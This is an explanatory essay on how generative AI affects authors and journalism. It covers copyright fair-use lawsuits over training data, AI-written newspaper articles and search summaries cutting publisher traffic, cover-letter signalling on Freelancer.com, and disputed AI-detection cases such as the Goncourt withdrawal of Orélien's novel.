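American judges now have to decide whether dilution counts as a legal harm. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for copying their books to train models, and the companies reply that this is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the copying serves a new purpose (called transformative use) and how it affects the market for the original work.

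Courts have usually looked for copies or close imitations that people might buy instead of the original. Judge Vince Chhabria considered a wider kind of harm in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Richard Kadrey and other authors brought over the training of Meta's models. He reasoned that a company might copy a romance novel, train a model on it and so help put many other romance novels on the market. These could reduce the original author's sales even if none resembled the original. He called such indirect substitution "highly relevant", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

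Chhabria still ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors had offered no real evidence of dilution, but he seemed unhappy about it. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes his view that in cases like this "the plaintiffs will often win" if they have better evidence about the market. A year later, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026), the authors asked him to authorise an appeal.

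The genre-fiction study addresses the questions he said future plaintiffs should answer: whether machine-written and human-written books compete, how that affects sales, and whether the effect will grow. One of its authors is a professor of copyright law, and they clearly wrote it with such cases in mind. It provides good evidence of competition and moderate evidence of lost sales. Plaintiffs still have to show that the copying caused the losses. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could fill Amazon with romance novels just as well, the harm would come from AI in general and not from the use of anyone's book without permission. The fifty-author experiment helps plaintiffs somewhat here, because training on an author's books made a model's prose much more appealing.

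Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the language of the top-selling books with that of existing books. They looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such expressions made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text and 37.7 percent in the 50 top earners with none. In 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the figure was 19.1 percent. This suggests that successful AI novels reuse unusual phrases more often, though human bestsellers reuse them nearly as much. The method can't show that any passage came from a particular book.

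Opponents of the dilution theory reject it even if the losses are real. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) recounts a hypothetical from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in which readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton*. The group argues that Quinn has no right to keep those books off the market if they don't copy hers, just as she could not stop another novelist from writing about dukes. The law professor Sag (2026) adds in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that copyright gives rights to individuals and so is a poor fit for a speculative harm to authors as a group. According to an article in Lawfare, judges may be unable to predict the harm at all, because new media have sometimes enlarged the market for older works.

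The first objection seems the strongest to me, because copyright has never protected writers from new books in the same genre. Defenders of the theory answer that a human rival doesn't need to copy thousands of novels to write one. Whether that difference should matter depends on what copyright is for, which can't be determined from sales figures.

### Payment for training

The largest payment to authors so far came from a case about piracy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also in 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and he rejected the dilution theory. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The law article *Training on Trial* (2026) calls it one of the largest copyright settlements in American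 history.

Many self-published authors earn less than $3,000 from a novel. But the $3,000 is a single payment for a pirated copy and does not set a price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a novel and scans it owes the author nothing more, no matter how many competing novels its model later helps to produce.

Authors want AI companies to license their work for training. The Authors Guild (2025), an American writers' organisation, told the government that companies had already signed dozens of AI licensing deals, although it understood that the largest AI firms had recently rejected most offers. It argued that professionally written books and journalism would cost those firms a tiny amount compared with what they spend on data centres and electricity. In a brief supporting the authors, the Copyright Alliance (2026) cites such deals as evidence that a market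 for training rights exists and that unpaid copying harms it. Sag replies that the deals don't prove a wider market, because firms may sign them to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit. Sag also argues that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible.

The argument about lost fees is also partly circular. An author loses a licence fee only if the company needed a licence, and whether it needed one is what the court has to decide. An argument based on lost book sales avoids this problem, which is one reason the evidence on dilution matters so much to both sides.

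The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by The New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Outsiders submitted 56 briefs, of which 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the companies and 8 neither. Kang reports that at least 44 of them discuss market dilution. OpenAI has cited 20 briefs in its favour, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Both sides had filed their final arguments by 24 November, but the court had not scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild, 2026, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*).

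## News written by machines and the business of journalism

AI can harm journalism in two ways. Publishers can use it to write articles that reporters used to write, which mainly threatens reporters' jobs. Search engines can also use it to answer questions so fully that readers never visit a newspaper's site. This threatens the income that pays reporters, even at papers that never use AI themselves.

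### What a news story costs before anyone writes it

Suppose a local reporter earns $30 an hour and spends three hours at a council meeting, an hour on the phone to councillors and an hour writing. The story costs $150, and the writing accounts for $30 of it. A language model that did all the writing for free would save 20 percent, or less once an editor had checked its draft against the reporter's notes. The earnings stories that news agencies automated with templates were different because the facts came in a table, so no reporter had to gather them.

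Producing the wording of news by machine is therefore nearly free, but gathering the facts often is not. A rival site can avoid both costs by having a program reword the finished council story in seconds, a task that used to take up a person's time. Copyright protects a reporter's sentences but generally not the facts in them.

### One American newspaper article in eleven

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, the detector used in the studies of Amazon's books, flagged 9.1 percent of the articles. It classified a little over half of those as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and machine text.

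Few of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles are likely to be false alarms. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. At that rate, people would have written about 190 of the flagged news articles. Opinion pieces may be easier to classify than news, though, and some flagged weather reports could come from the older template programs. GPTZero, a second detector, agreed with Pangram on 78 percent of a sample that Pangram had called AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for Pangram. The true share could be a percentage point or two below 9 percent, or above 9 percent if Pangram missed some AI-generated articles.

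Newspapers seem to use AI more when the facts are already available than when reporters have to find them. Weather stories, which start from forecast data, had an average Pangram AI score of 27.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for crime and law stories, where somebody has to ask the police what happened. Science and technology stories scored 16.1 percent, perhaps because press releases supply much of the material. Small papers also use AI far more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger papers.

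At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, machine text turns up mostly in opinion pieces. Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of these in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7 percent of the three papers' news articles. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives account for most of it, and the regular columnists hardly used AI at all. Farhad Manjoo's fear of 2020, that a program would replace newspaper columnists, has not come true at these papers. (The people who ghostwrite for politicians may have more to worry about.)

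Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. A missing disclosure isn't always deceptive, since a reporter may have used AI only to tidy a few paragraphs, and Pangram's "mixed" label can't show what the AI did.

The clearest case of deception the researchers describe is a newspaper called the Argonaut. Pangram flagged every article under its bylines as AI-generated, and when the researchers looked for the reporters, they found no trace of any staff. The bylines themselves gave readers false information. Pangram also flagged replies in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column whose readers write in about their own troubles and presumably hope that a person will answer.

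The researchers checked 100 AI-generated articles and 100 human-written ones by hand for false or unsupported claims, such as made-up quotations and wrong statistics. They found at least one in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. The two groups came from different newspapers and covered different topics, so the use of AI may not explain the whole difference. Small newspapers with few editors would probably make more mistakes even without AI.

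If those rates held for the whole sample, about 4,000 of the AI-generated articles and 8,500 of the human-written ones would contain such a claim. Leaving out the mixed articles, AI would then account for about 5 percent of the articles and a third of the faulty ones. The third is based on only five faulty human articles, so the real fraction could easily be a fifth or a half. To catch the errors, an editor would have to check every quotation and figure in a machine's draft, which uses up much of the time the program saved. The audit suggests that many papers skip these checks.

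### Labels, credibility and the wish to read

Publishers have a modest reason not to disclose their use of AI. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) pooled 30 experiments and found that readers thought news slightly less credible when they believed a machine had written it. This belief did not change their broader evaluations of the articles overall, but it lowered them for social and political topics. Kim, Lee and Park later analyzed 31 studies and also found that an AI label slightly reduced credibility. The fiction experiments found a small penalty too.

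In the first analysis, a label lowered evaluations more when a machine had actually written the article, whereas in the second it lowered credibility more when a person had. The results could both be right because the analyses measure different things, but neither is a safe basis for a newspaper's policy.

The wording of the label seems to matter for news. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted." Readers of fiction, however, marked down work with either label about equally.

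An article's credibility is also a poor guide to whether people want to read it. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) cites a Swiss survey in which 29 percent of people said they would read news written entirely by AI and 55 percent said they would read news written with its help. Perhaps the reluctant readers expect bad articles and would change their minds after seeing good ones.

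The team tested this in May 2024 with 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland, who rated excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. Some read articles by the public broadcaster's journalists, some read ChatGPT's rewrites of those articles, and the rest read articles that ChatGPT wrote from the headline and opening summary alone. The three kinds of article scored almost the same for credibility, readability and expertise. Statistical tests ruled out any difference larger than 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

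The researchers then told everyone how their excerpts had been made. People who learned that AI was involved were more willing to read the rest of the article, by 0.57 points for the rewrites and 0.70 for the fully machine-written versions. Gilardi and colleagues put this down to curiosity, which seems right, since someone who has just been fooled will want a second look. But the study did not detect that these people were any more willing to read AI-generated news in future than those who had read the journalists' work.

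ChatGPT wrote some of the study's articles from only a headline and summary. It had no reporter's notes, so it had to fill in any further details from its training or by guessing. Readers still found the articles as credible as the originals, because they could not check the facts and could judge only the wording. A publisher could therefore cut its reporting without readers noticing, at least until something it printed turned out to be false.

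### Readers who get the answer from Google

Google began showing AI Overviews, machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, in May 2024. The pessimists' argument assumes that readers like machine prose and want whole articles of it, but a reader who does neither may still not click through to an article if a four-sentence summary tells her enough.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18 percent of their searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. In about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary, they clicked on a source it cited. They ended their browsing session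 after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

However, these are different searches, and Google may show summaries for questions that need only a quick answer anyway. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. They also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so they probably misclassified some, which would tend to make the gap look smaller than it was.

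*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids both problems. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension and kept it for up to two weeks. For some, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Others saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of 38 percent. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups behaved alike, as they should if the summaries caused the difference.

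Summaries appeared for about 42 percent of searches in this study, so they removed roughly ten clicks from every 100 searches. People did not search more often to compensate. They were also no more satisfied with their searches when they had the summaries, and most did not work out what the experiment was about. Agarwal and Sen later reported a 39.8 percent drop in clicks. They also reported that the remaining clicks were no better for publishers, since visitors stayed on the sites for about as long in both groups, although Google had claimed that its summaries send websites higher-quality visits.

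The 38 percent applies to websites of all kinds. News sites accounted for only 5 percent of the links in both the summaries and ordinary results in Pew's data, according to Business Today's *Users are clicking less when Google shows AI Overviews on search* (2025). The loss for a whole site is also smaller than the loss per search, because people arrive by other routes. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent.

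As a rough estimate, suppose a newspaper gets half of its visits from Google, and 42 percent of those come from searches that now show a summary. If the summaries remove 38 percent of those clicks, the paper loses 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.38, or about 8 percent, of its visits. If all its revenue comes from advertising and each visit earns the same amount, its revenue also falls by 8 percent. Its spending on reporters and rent stays the same, so a paper with a profit margin of 5 percent would start to lose money. The loss would be smaller if breaking news triggers fewer summaries than health questions do, which may be the case.

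Newspaper traffic data are consistent with a loss of this kind but don't establish its cause. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* tracks 30 large newspaper sites. Before May 2024, visits from people who went straight to a site declined moderately, while visits from search held steady. After that month, both declined. But Google changed how it ranks results in August 2024, which could explain some of the lost search traffic.

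The effect on newsroom jobs is harder to see. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of these publishers' job advertisements, but that share can rise because a company has stopped hiring salespeople, and advertisements don't record layoffs. Business Today describes a significant wave of redundancies in journalism over the same years. Newspapers were cutting staff long before chatbots, so redundancies alone are also weak evidence about AI.

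The study found that interactive elements on the large newspapers' pages grew by 68 percent relative to retailers' sites, and that the new pages were mostly images. It found no faster growth in their text or article pages, even though text has become cheaper to produce. Favoring interactive elements and images looks sensible if a summary can replace a paragraph more easily than it can replace an interactive map.

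### Blocking and licensing

A publisher can ask AI companies' programs to stay away by adding a few lines to a file on its site. About three quarters of the 30 papers blocked OpenAI this way at some point, mostly from the middle of 2023. Their weekly visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks, relative to papers that had not blocked. A panel of human readers showed a similar fall, which suggests that the missing visits were not just those of the programs, although the panel estimate's margin of error includes no change.

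The study's main explanation is that chatbots mention a newspaper less if it blocks them, so fewer people think of going to it. That effect would be surprisingly quick, given how few readers chatbots were sending to newspapers at the time. The estimates also stop being statistically clear after about 20 weeks. The safer conclusion is that blocking did not bring readers back.

*When Search Eats the Web* models what happens if the best publishers block AI programs. AI answers draw on a shared stock of web pages, and publishers lose the visits that used to fund those pages. Publishers with other income, such as subscriptions, then withdraw their pages, and the quality of the remaining stock falls. Consistent with the model's prediction, about a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI programs, compared with a tenth of the top million.

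*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the European Commission and Britain's competition authority have both targeted Google's AI summaries directly. The British authority wants publishers to be able to keep their work out of the summaries without leaving Google's search results. Stronach, in *Study*, reports that Google will test such controls in Britain first. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen objected that the controls do nothing to get publishers paid. They might not restore many visits either, because if one newspaper opts out, Google can still write a summary from other sites, and the reader still has no need to click.

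Licensing would pay publishers for the use of their work, but Agarwal and Sen argue that a fee can replace lost advertising more easily than lost readers. Suppose the newspaper in the earlier example loses 800,000 of its 10 million monthly visits. At 2 cents of advertising per visit, it loses $16,000 a month. If one visit in 2,000 also led to a subscription worth $100, it loses another $40,000. A licence that exactly covered the lost advertising would make up less than a third of the total. These figures are invented, and a newspaper without subscriptions would lose only the advertising revenue.

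Paying publishers each time a summary cites them has a similar weakness, because citations produced only about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment. Bargaining power also matters, since a national newspaper can negotiate with an AI company but a local paper probably can't, even if its reporter was the only one at the council meeting. Licensing could therefore help support national news, which already has many sources, but do little for reporting that nobody would replace.

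### Whether fakes make a trusted newspaper more valuable

Optimists about journalism argue that a flood of cheap, unreliable material will send people back to newspapers they trust. The economist Filipe Campante, quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, said that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". Economists use much the same argument to explain why diamonds, which are scarce, cost more than water, which is plentiful.

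In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) explain how AI fakes could make a good newspaper more valuable to readers even if they trust every source less. Suppose that 2 percent of the items in a good newspaper are false, compared with 10 percent of those a reader sees on social media, and that AI fakes raise these figures to 3 and 20 percent. The reader is right to trust both less. But switching from social media to the newspaper now spares her 17 false items in every hundred, up from 8, so the newspaper is worth more to her. The argument works only if the newspaper keeps most of the fakes out.

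The team tested the idea with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94 percent of them subscribers, took a short quiz. Half of the readers, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. They got only 28 percent of the answers right. The other half had to say which countries similar pictures were taken in, and got 88 percent right.

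The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It slightly lowered their trust in every news source they were asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, and did not measurably change how much they said they would pay for news. Yet they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. The extra visits faded within a few weeks, but five months later the share of readers still subscribed was 1.2 percentage points higher among those who had taken the AI quiz.

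Cancellations were almost a third lower in the AI group, but few readers cancelled in either group. Among the 6,158 readers whose subscriptions the team could follow, that works out to roughly 90 cancellations in the AI group and 126 in the other. The difference is only about 37 people, and the margin of error for the effect runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues value the effect at €456,000 a year. Since 37 subscribers could not bring in that much, the estimate must assume that the quiz would work about as well on far more readers.

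The AI quiz was also much harder than the other one, and failing a quiz might itself affect people. The team mainly answers that readers who took no quiz behaved like those who took the easy one. A larger trial would help more. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists announce their experiments in advance, lists a completed trial with about 100,000 subscribers of a large German news outlet.

The experiment is decent evidence that reminding readers how convincing fakes are can help a trusted newspaper keep its subscribers. It is much weaker evidence that cheap text raises the value of reporting, because the fakes were pictures and nearly everyone in the experiment had already decided that this newspaper was worth paying for. The extra visits came almost entirely from heavy readers. People who have never paid for news might respond to the same quiz by trusting nobody. A small local paper that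 prints unchecked machine text also gives up the trustworthiness that the theory depends on.

### Il Foglio's month of ChatGPT

Another newspaper tried to show its readers the difference by printing the machine's work. For a month starting in March 2025, Il Foglio, a small conservative daily in Italy, came with a four-page supplement written by ChatGPT. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Experiment* (2025) reports that the editor, Claudio Cerasa, gave ChatGPT instructions each morning and printed the results with a note saying that AI had written them. He dropped articles with too many errors but left the errors in the rest so that readers could see what kind of mistakes AI makes.

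Cerasa says newsstand sales rose by 60 percent on the first day. This shows that people were curious about the first newspaper of its kind, but a second newspaper written by ChatGPT would not be a novelty. Buyers also got the ordinary paper, so nobody can say what they would have paid for the supplement alone.

The supplement was far better at opinion than at news. It imitated a famously bad-tempered columnist attacking the idea of a newspaper written by robots, and it reviewed a bestseller so harshly that the author had ChatGPT write a reply. The Fix's *Il Foglio AI and the automation of opinion journalism* was critical, calling the articles confident, provocative and "entirely unverifiable". Cerasa's complaints were about reporting. He found that ChatGPT never came back from an assignment to say that the idea was wrong, as a journalist might, and that it noticed only what was already easy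 to find.

*A first assessment of Foglio AI* (2025), an AI-written article in Il Foglio, explains that the newspaper's journalists asked the questions and supervised the answers. The Foglio AI supplement therefore still needed people, but mostly to choose subjects and hardly at all to gather facts. This can work for opinion pieces about Putin or Trump because other newspapers have already paid for the reporting.

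Cerasa has kept a weekly AI section. He also plans to use AI for occasional articles on subjects in which his staff of 22 has no expertise, according to The News International's *Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony*. This saves him the cost of a specialist, but his editors are least likely to notice the AI's mistakes on those subjects.

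## What a text shows about the person who signs it

Cerasa knows which of his articles a program wrote, but an employer or agent reading a stranger's cover letter or novel usually doesn't know whether a program wrote it. Both read partly for evidence about the sender, so a text can improve and still become less useful to them.

### Why a careful letter used to mean something

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an act can reveal a person's hidden quality only if the act is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

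Suppose a careful letter is enough to win a job, and the job is worth $50 to anyone who gets it. An able applicant sees at once what the job involves and needs an hour to write the letter, time worth $20 to her. A weak applicant would need four hours, worth $80.

| How applicants write the letter | Able applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Gains $30 | Would lose $30, so doesn't write |
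| With a tool that halves the time | Gains $40 | Gains $10 |
| With a program that does it all | Gains $50 | Gains $50 |

In the first row, the employer can safely hire whoever sends a careful letter, even for a job that involves no writing, because the job is worth more than the letter costs one applicant and less than it costs the other. In the second row, both applicants write, so the employer can't use the letter to tell them apart, even though letters still take time. Asking for something longer could restore the signal there, but it wouldn't help in the third row, where extra length adds no cost.

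The example assumes that the program helps everyone equally. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can also make skill easier to see under some conditions. That could happen if the program helped able people much more than weak ones.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where clients post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how closely each proposal addressed the job, and reused proposals got no credit for tailoring. Click records showed how long each freelancer took to apply after opening the job post.

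Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half on a proposal. Clients could still learn a good deal about a freelancer from that small effort. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Freelancers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

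By the spring of 2024 the same improvement in a proposal was worth only $15. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores were more spread out than before, so proposals had not all come to look the same. But a high score no longer predicted good work, while the time a freelancer spent, which clients can't see, still did.

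Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if clients could learn nothing from proposals. They couldn't work out who lost jobs from later hiring alone, because AI was also changing the jobs themselves. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers got hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able freelancers tend to need higher pay to take a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't win by underbidding. Clients were barely worse off, since they got less able workers but paid about 5 percent less.

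These numbers come from a model, not from observed hiring. The model assumes that proposals become worthless, but real clients still gave them some weight, so the actual shift was probably smaller.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site in the months around the AI tool's launch in April 2023. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the others served as a comparison group. Using it made letters much better tailored, especially for people who had tailored theirs least before. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the client weakened by 52 percent.

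The link also weakened for letters that freelancers had written without the tool. Clients couldn't tell which letters had been written with it, so freelancers who kept writing their own lost some of the benefit. Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in wages over the first five months. That is consistent with the simulation's main result, because different people can get the jobs while the totals stay the same.

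Most freelancers sent the tool's letters with few or no changes, but a given freelancer was more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that recruiters valued good letters written by people more highly after learning that applicants were using language models. Applicants can benefit from this only if recruiters can tell that a person wrote the letter.

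### Polished prose in scientific papers

Journal editors and reviewers use good writing as a shortcut for judging research, because a team that can explain its work precisely has often done it carefully.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this shortcut on 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They measured the prose's complexity by the length of its words and sentences, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a journal or at a conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers that seemed to be written without AI, but a worse chance among those that seemed to be written with its help.

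The reversal needs explaining, because the link could have just disappeared, as it did for letters. Complex prose may now show how much of the writing an author left to the program, and authors who leave it the most may have the least to say. The study can't test this, and it isn't evidence that AI makes research worse, since authors chose for themselves whether to use it. June 2024 is also early to judge a paper posted a few months before, although the result held after adjustments for month and field. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

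Researchers posted 36 to 60 percent more papers, depending on the archive, once they began using language models. The increase was largest, at 43 to 89 percent, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write English as a second language. Editors who rewarded fluent English were partly rewarding where a scientist had grown up, and science loses nothing when they stop doing that. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that busy reviewers may rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would put many of the same people back at a disadvantage.

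### Submissions from strangers

On 20 February 2023 the American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had counted about 500 machine-written submissions that month, alongside some 700 by people. Clarke found most of the machine-written stories bad and easy to recognise, but somebody still had to open each one to reject it. At five minutes each, 500 stories take up a full working week.

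In the past, a story took days or weeks to write, so the magazine received few submissions and could assume that nearly all of them came from serious writers. It reopened to submissions in March, but while it was closed it turned away serious writers too.

Literary agents have a similar problem with query letters, the one-page pitches authors send for their books. The letters follow a formula of a hook, a short summary and a couple of comparable titles, and a program can follow it as well as most novelists can. An agent who used to reject clumsy letters without opening the manuscript now has to read pages from everybody or find another way to choose.

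### Two withdrawn novels

In March 2026, Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, the horror novel that Lionel Shriver used as an example. Its author, Mia Ballard, who had first published it herself, denied writing it with AI and blamed an editor. If her account is true, the book contains machine-written text, but she did not lie about it. Readers cannot tell from the prose whether her account is true. The withdrawal showed that Hachette no longer trusted the book, but not how much of it a program had written or who had used the program.

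There is more evidence in the case of Thélyson Orélien, but still no clear answer. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), won the French bookseller Fnac's prize for best novel and was longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary award. Then an anonymous account on X claimed that a program had written almost all of it. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that an analysis with the detector Pangram supported the claim. Pangram's maker had no doubt that the book contained AI text, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and somewhat uncertain.

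On 25 September 2026 the Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its list, calling it "in all likelihood" largely the product of AI. The academy also cited allegations of plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work, according to *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* (Glorieux, 2026). *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Orélien denied using AI, called the campaign against him racially motivated and promised a file that would prove he wrote the book. In October he admitted copying passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, but still denied using AI in the novel.

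His Quebec publisher, Boréal, went on selling the book until 21 October, when it broke with him. It said that new evidence showed AI had played a part in the writing, although he had repeatedly assured it otherwise, as La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) reports. The evidence was AI-related traces in the metadata of his working files, the hidden information that software stores with a document. The same day, Orélien acknowledged using AI for "research", according to Bossa (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*. He continued to say that he had written the book himself. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, over undisclosed AI use. (Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest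 in how such cases turn out.)

The old plagiarism is therefore established, and so is some use of AI while he was working on the novel, but nobody has shown publicly that a program wrote its sentences. Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* that the traces do not reveal what the AI did. Boréal itself said there may never be a definitive answer.

The case that a program wrote most of the book rests mainly on detectors. According to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, said that all the detectors agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be, because detectors look for similar patterns and may misjudge the same unusual text. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, sees the affair as part of a history in which people are too quick to suspect Black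 intelligence of being a fraud. This case alone can't show whether that happened here. It would help to know whose books the anonymous account had checked before it accused Orélien.

### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

The detector that Kusumegi and colleagues built is a simple example. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. The principle behind such a comparison is:

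odds that a machine wrote it = odds before reading × (chance that a machine would use these words ÷ chance that a person would)

If a word appears in 20 of 1,000 machine abstracts but only 2 of 1,000 human ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the abstract by ten. Commercial detectors such as Pangram learn from many examples and can pick up subtler patterns than single words, but they too estimate a probability. Kusumegi and colleagues say their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the machine's text.

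Cui and colleagues call current detectors error-prone and unreliable, citing a 2023 test. Newer detectors do better on human text. In the study of American newspapers, one of them, Pangram, wrongly flagged only about 0.1 percent of opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. But in the study of fifty authors, it missed nearly all the excerpts written by fine-tuned models. Detectors are therefore most likely to catch people who don't try to hide that they used AI.

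Even with an error rate of 0.1 percent, how much to trust a detector's flag depends on how likely it was, before the scan, that a machine wrote the text. Suppose a detector flags 0.1 percent of human-written novels and 90 percent of machine-written ones, and a publisher uses it to scan 10,000 manuscripts.

| Machine-written before the scan | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged authors who are innocent |
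|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 53% |

A flag is nearly conclusive when the manuscript comes from a pile of mostly machine-written books. It means much less when there is strong evidence that the author wrote the book, which puts the author in one of the lower rows. Someone who scans 10,000 human-written novels looking for a scandal will still find about ten that are flagged.

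The 0.1 percent false-flag rate comes from newspaper articles, and the rate for novels may differ, particularly in French. A longer text also has more chances to be flagged. If a detector checks a novel in 200 passages and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, a novel written without AI has about an 18 percent chance of being flagged at least once. A publisher should therefore care a great deal whether a detector flagged one page or most of the book.

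In November 2026 the British agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a publisher ran it through the AI detector Pangram, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). The deals being undone reportedly include a two-book sale in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it.

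O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted on Substack, says that she heard of the concerns at nine that morning. She had already seen eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. Two other detectors reportedly did not flag the book, and nobody has shown whether Pangram, which did, was right. An agent still has reasons to act before anyone knows. Publishers may stop trusting her whole list if she keeps offering a machine-written book. Dropping an honest author would lose her only one commission, but it may end the author's career.

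### Ways to prove that a person wrote it

Spence's condition is a good test of the proposed remedies. A proof of authorship has to be much easier to produce for someone who wrote the book than for someone who didn't.

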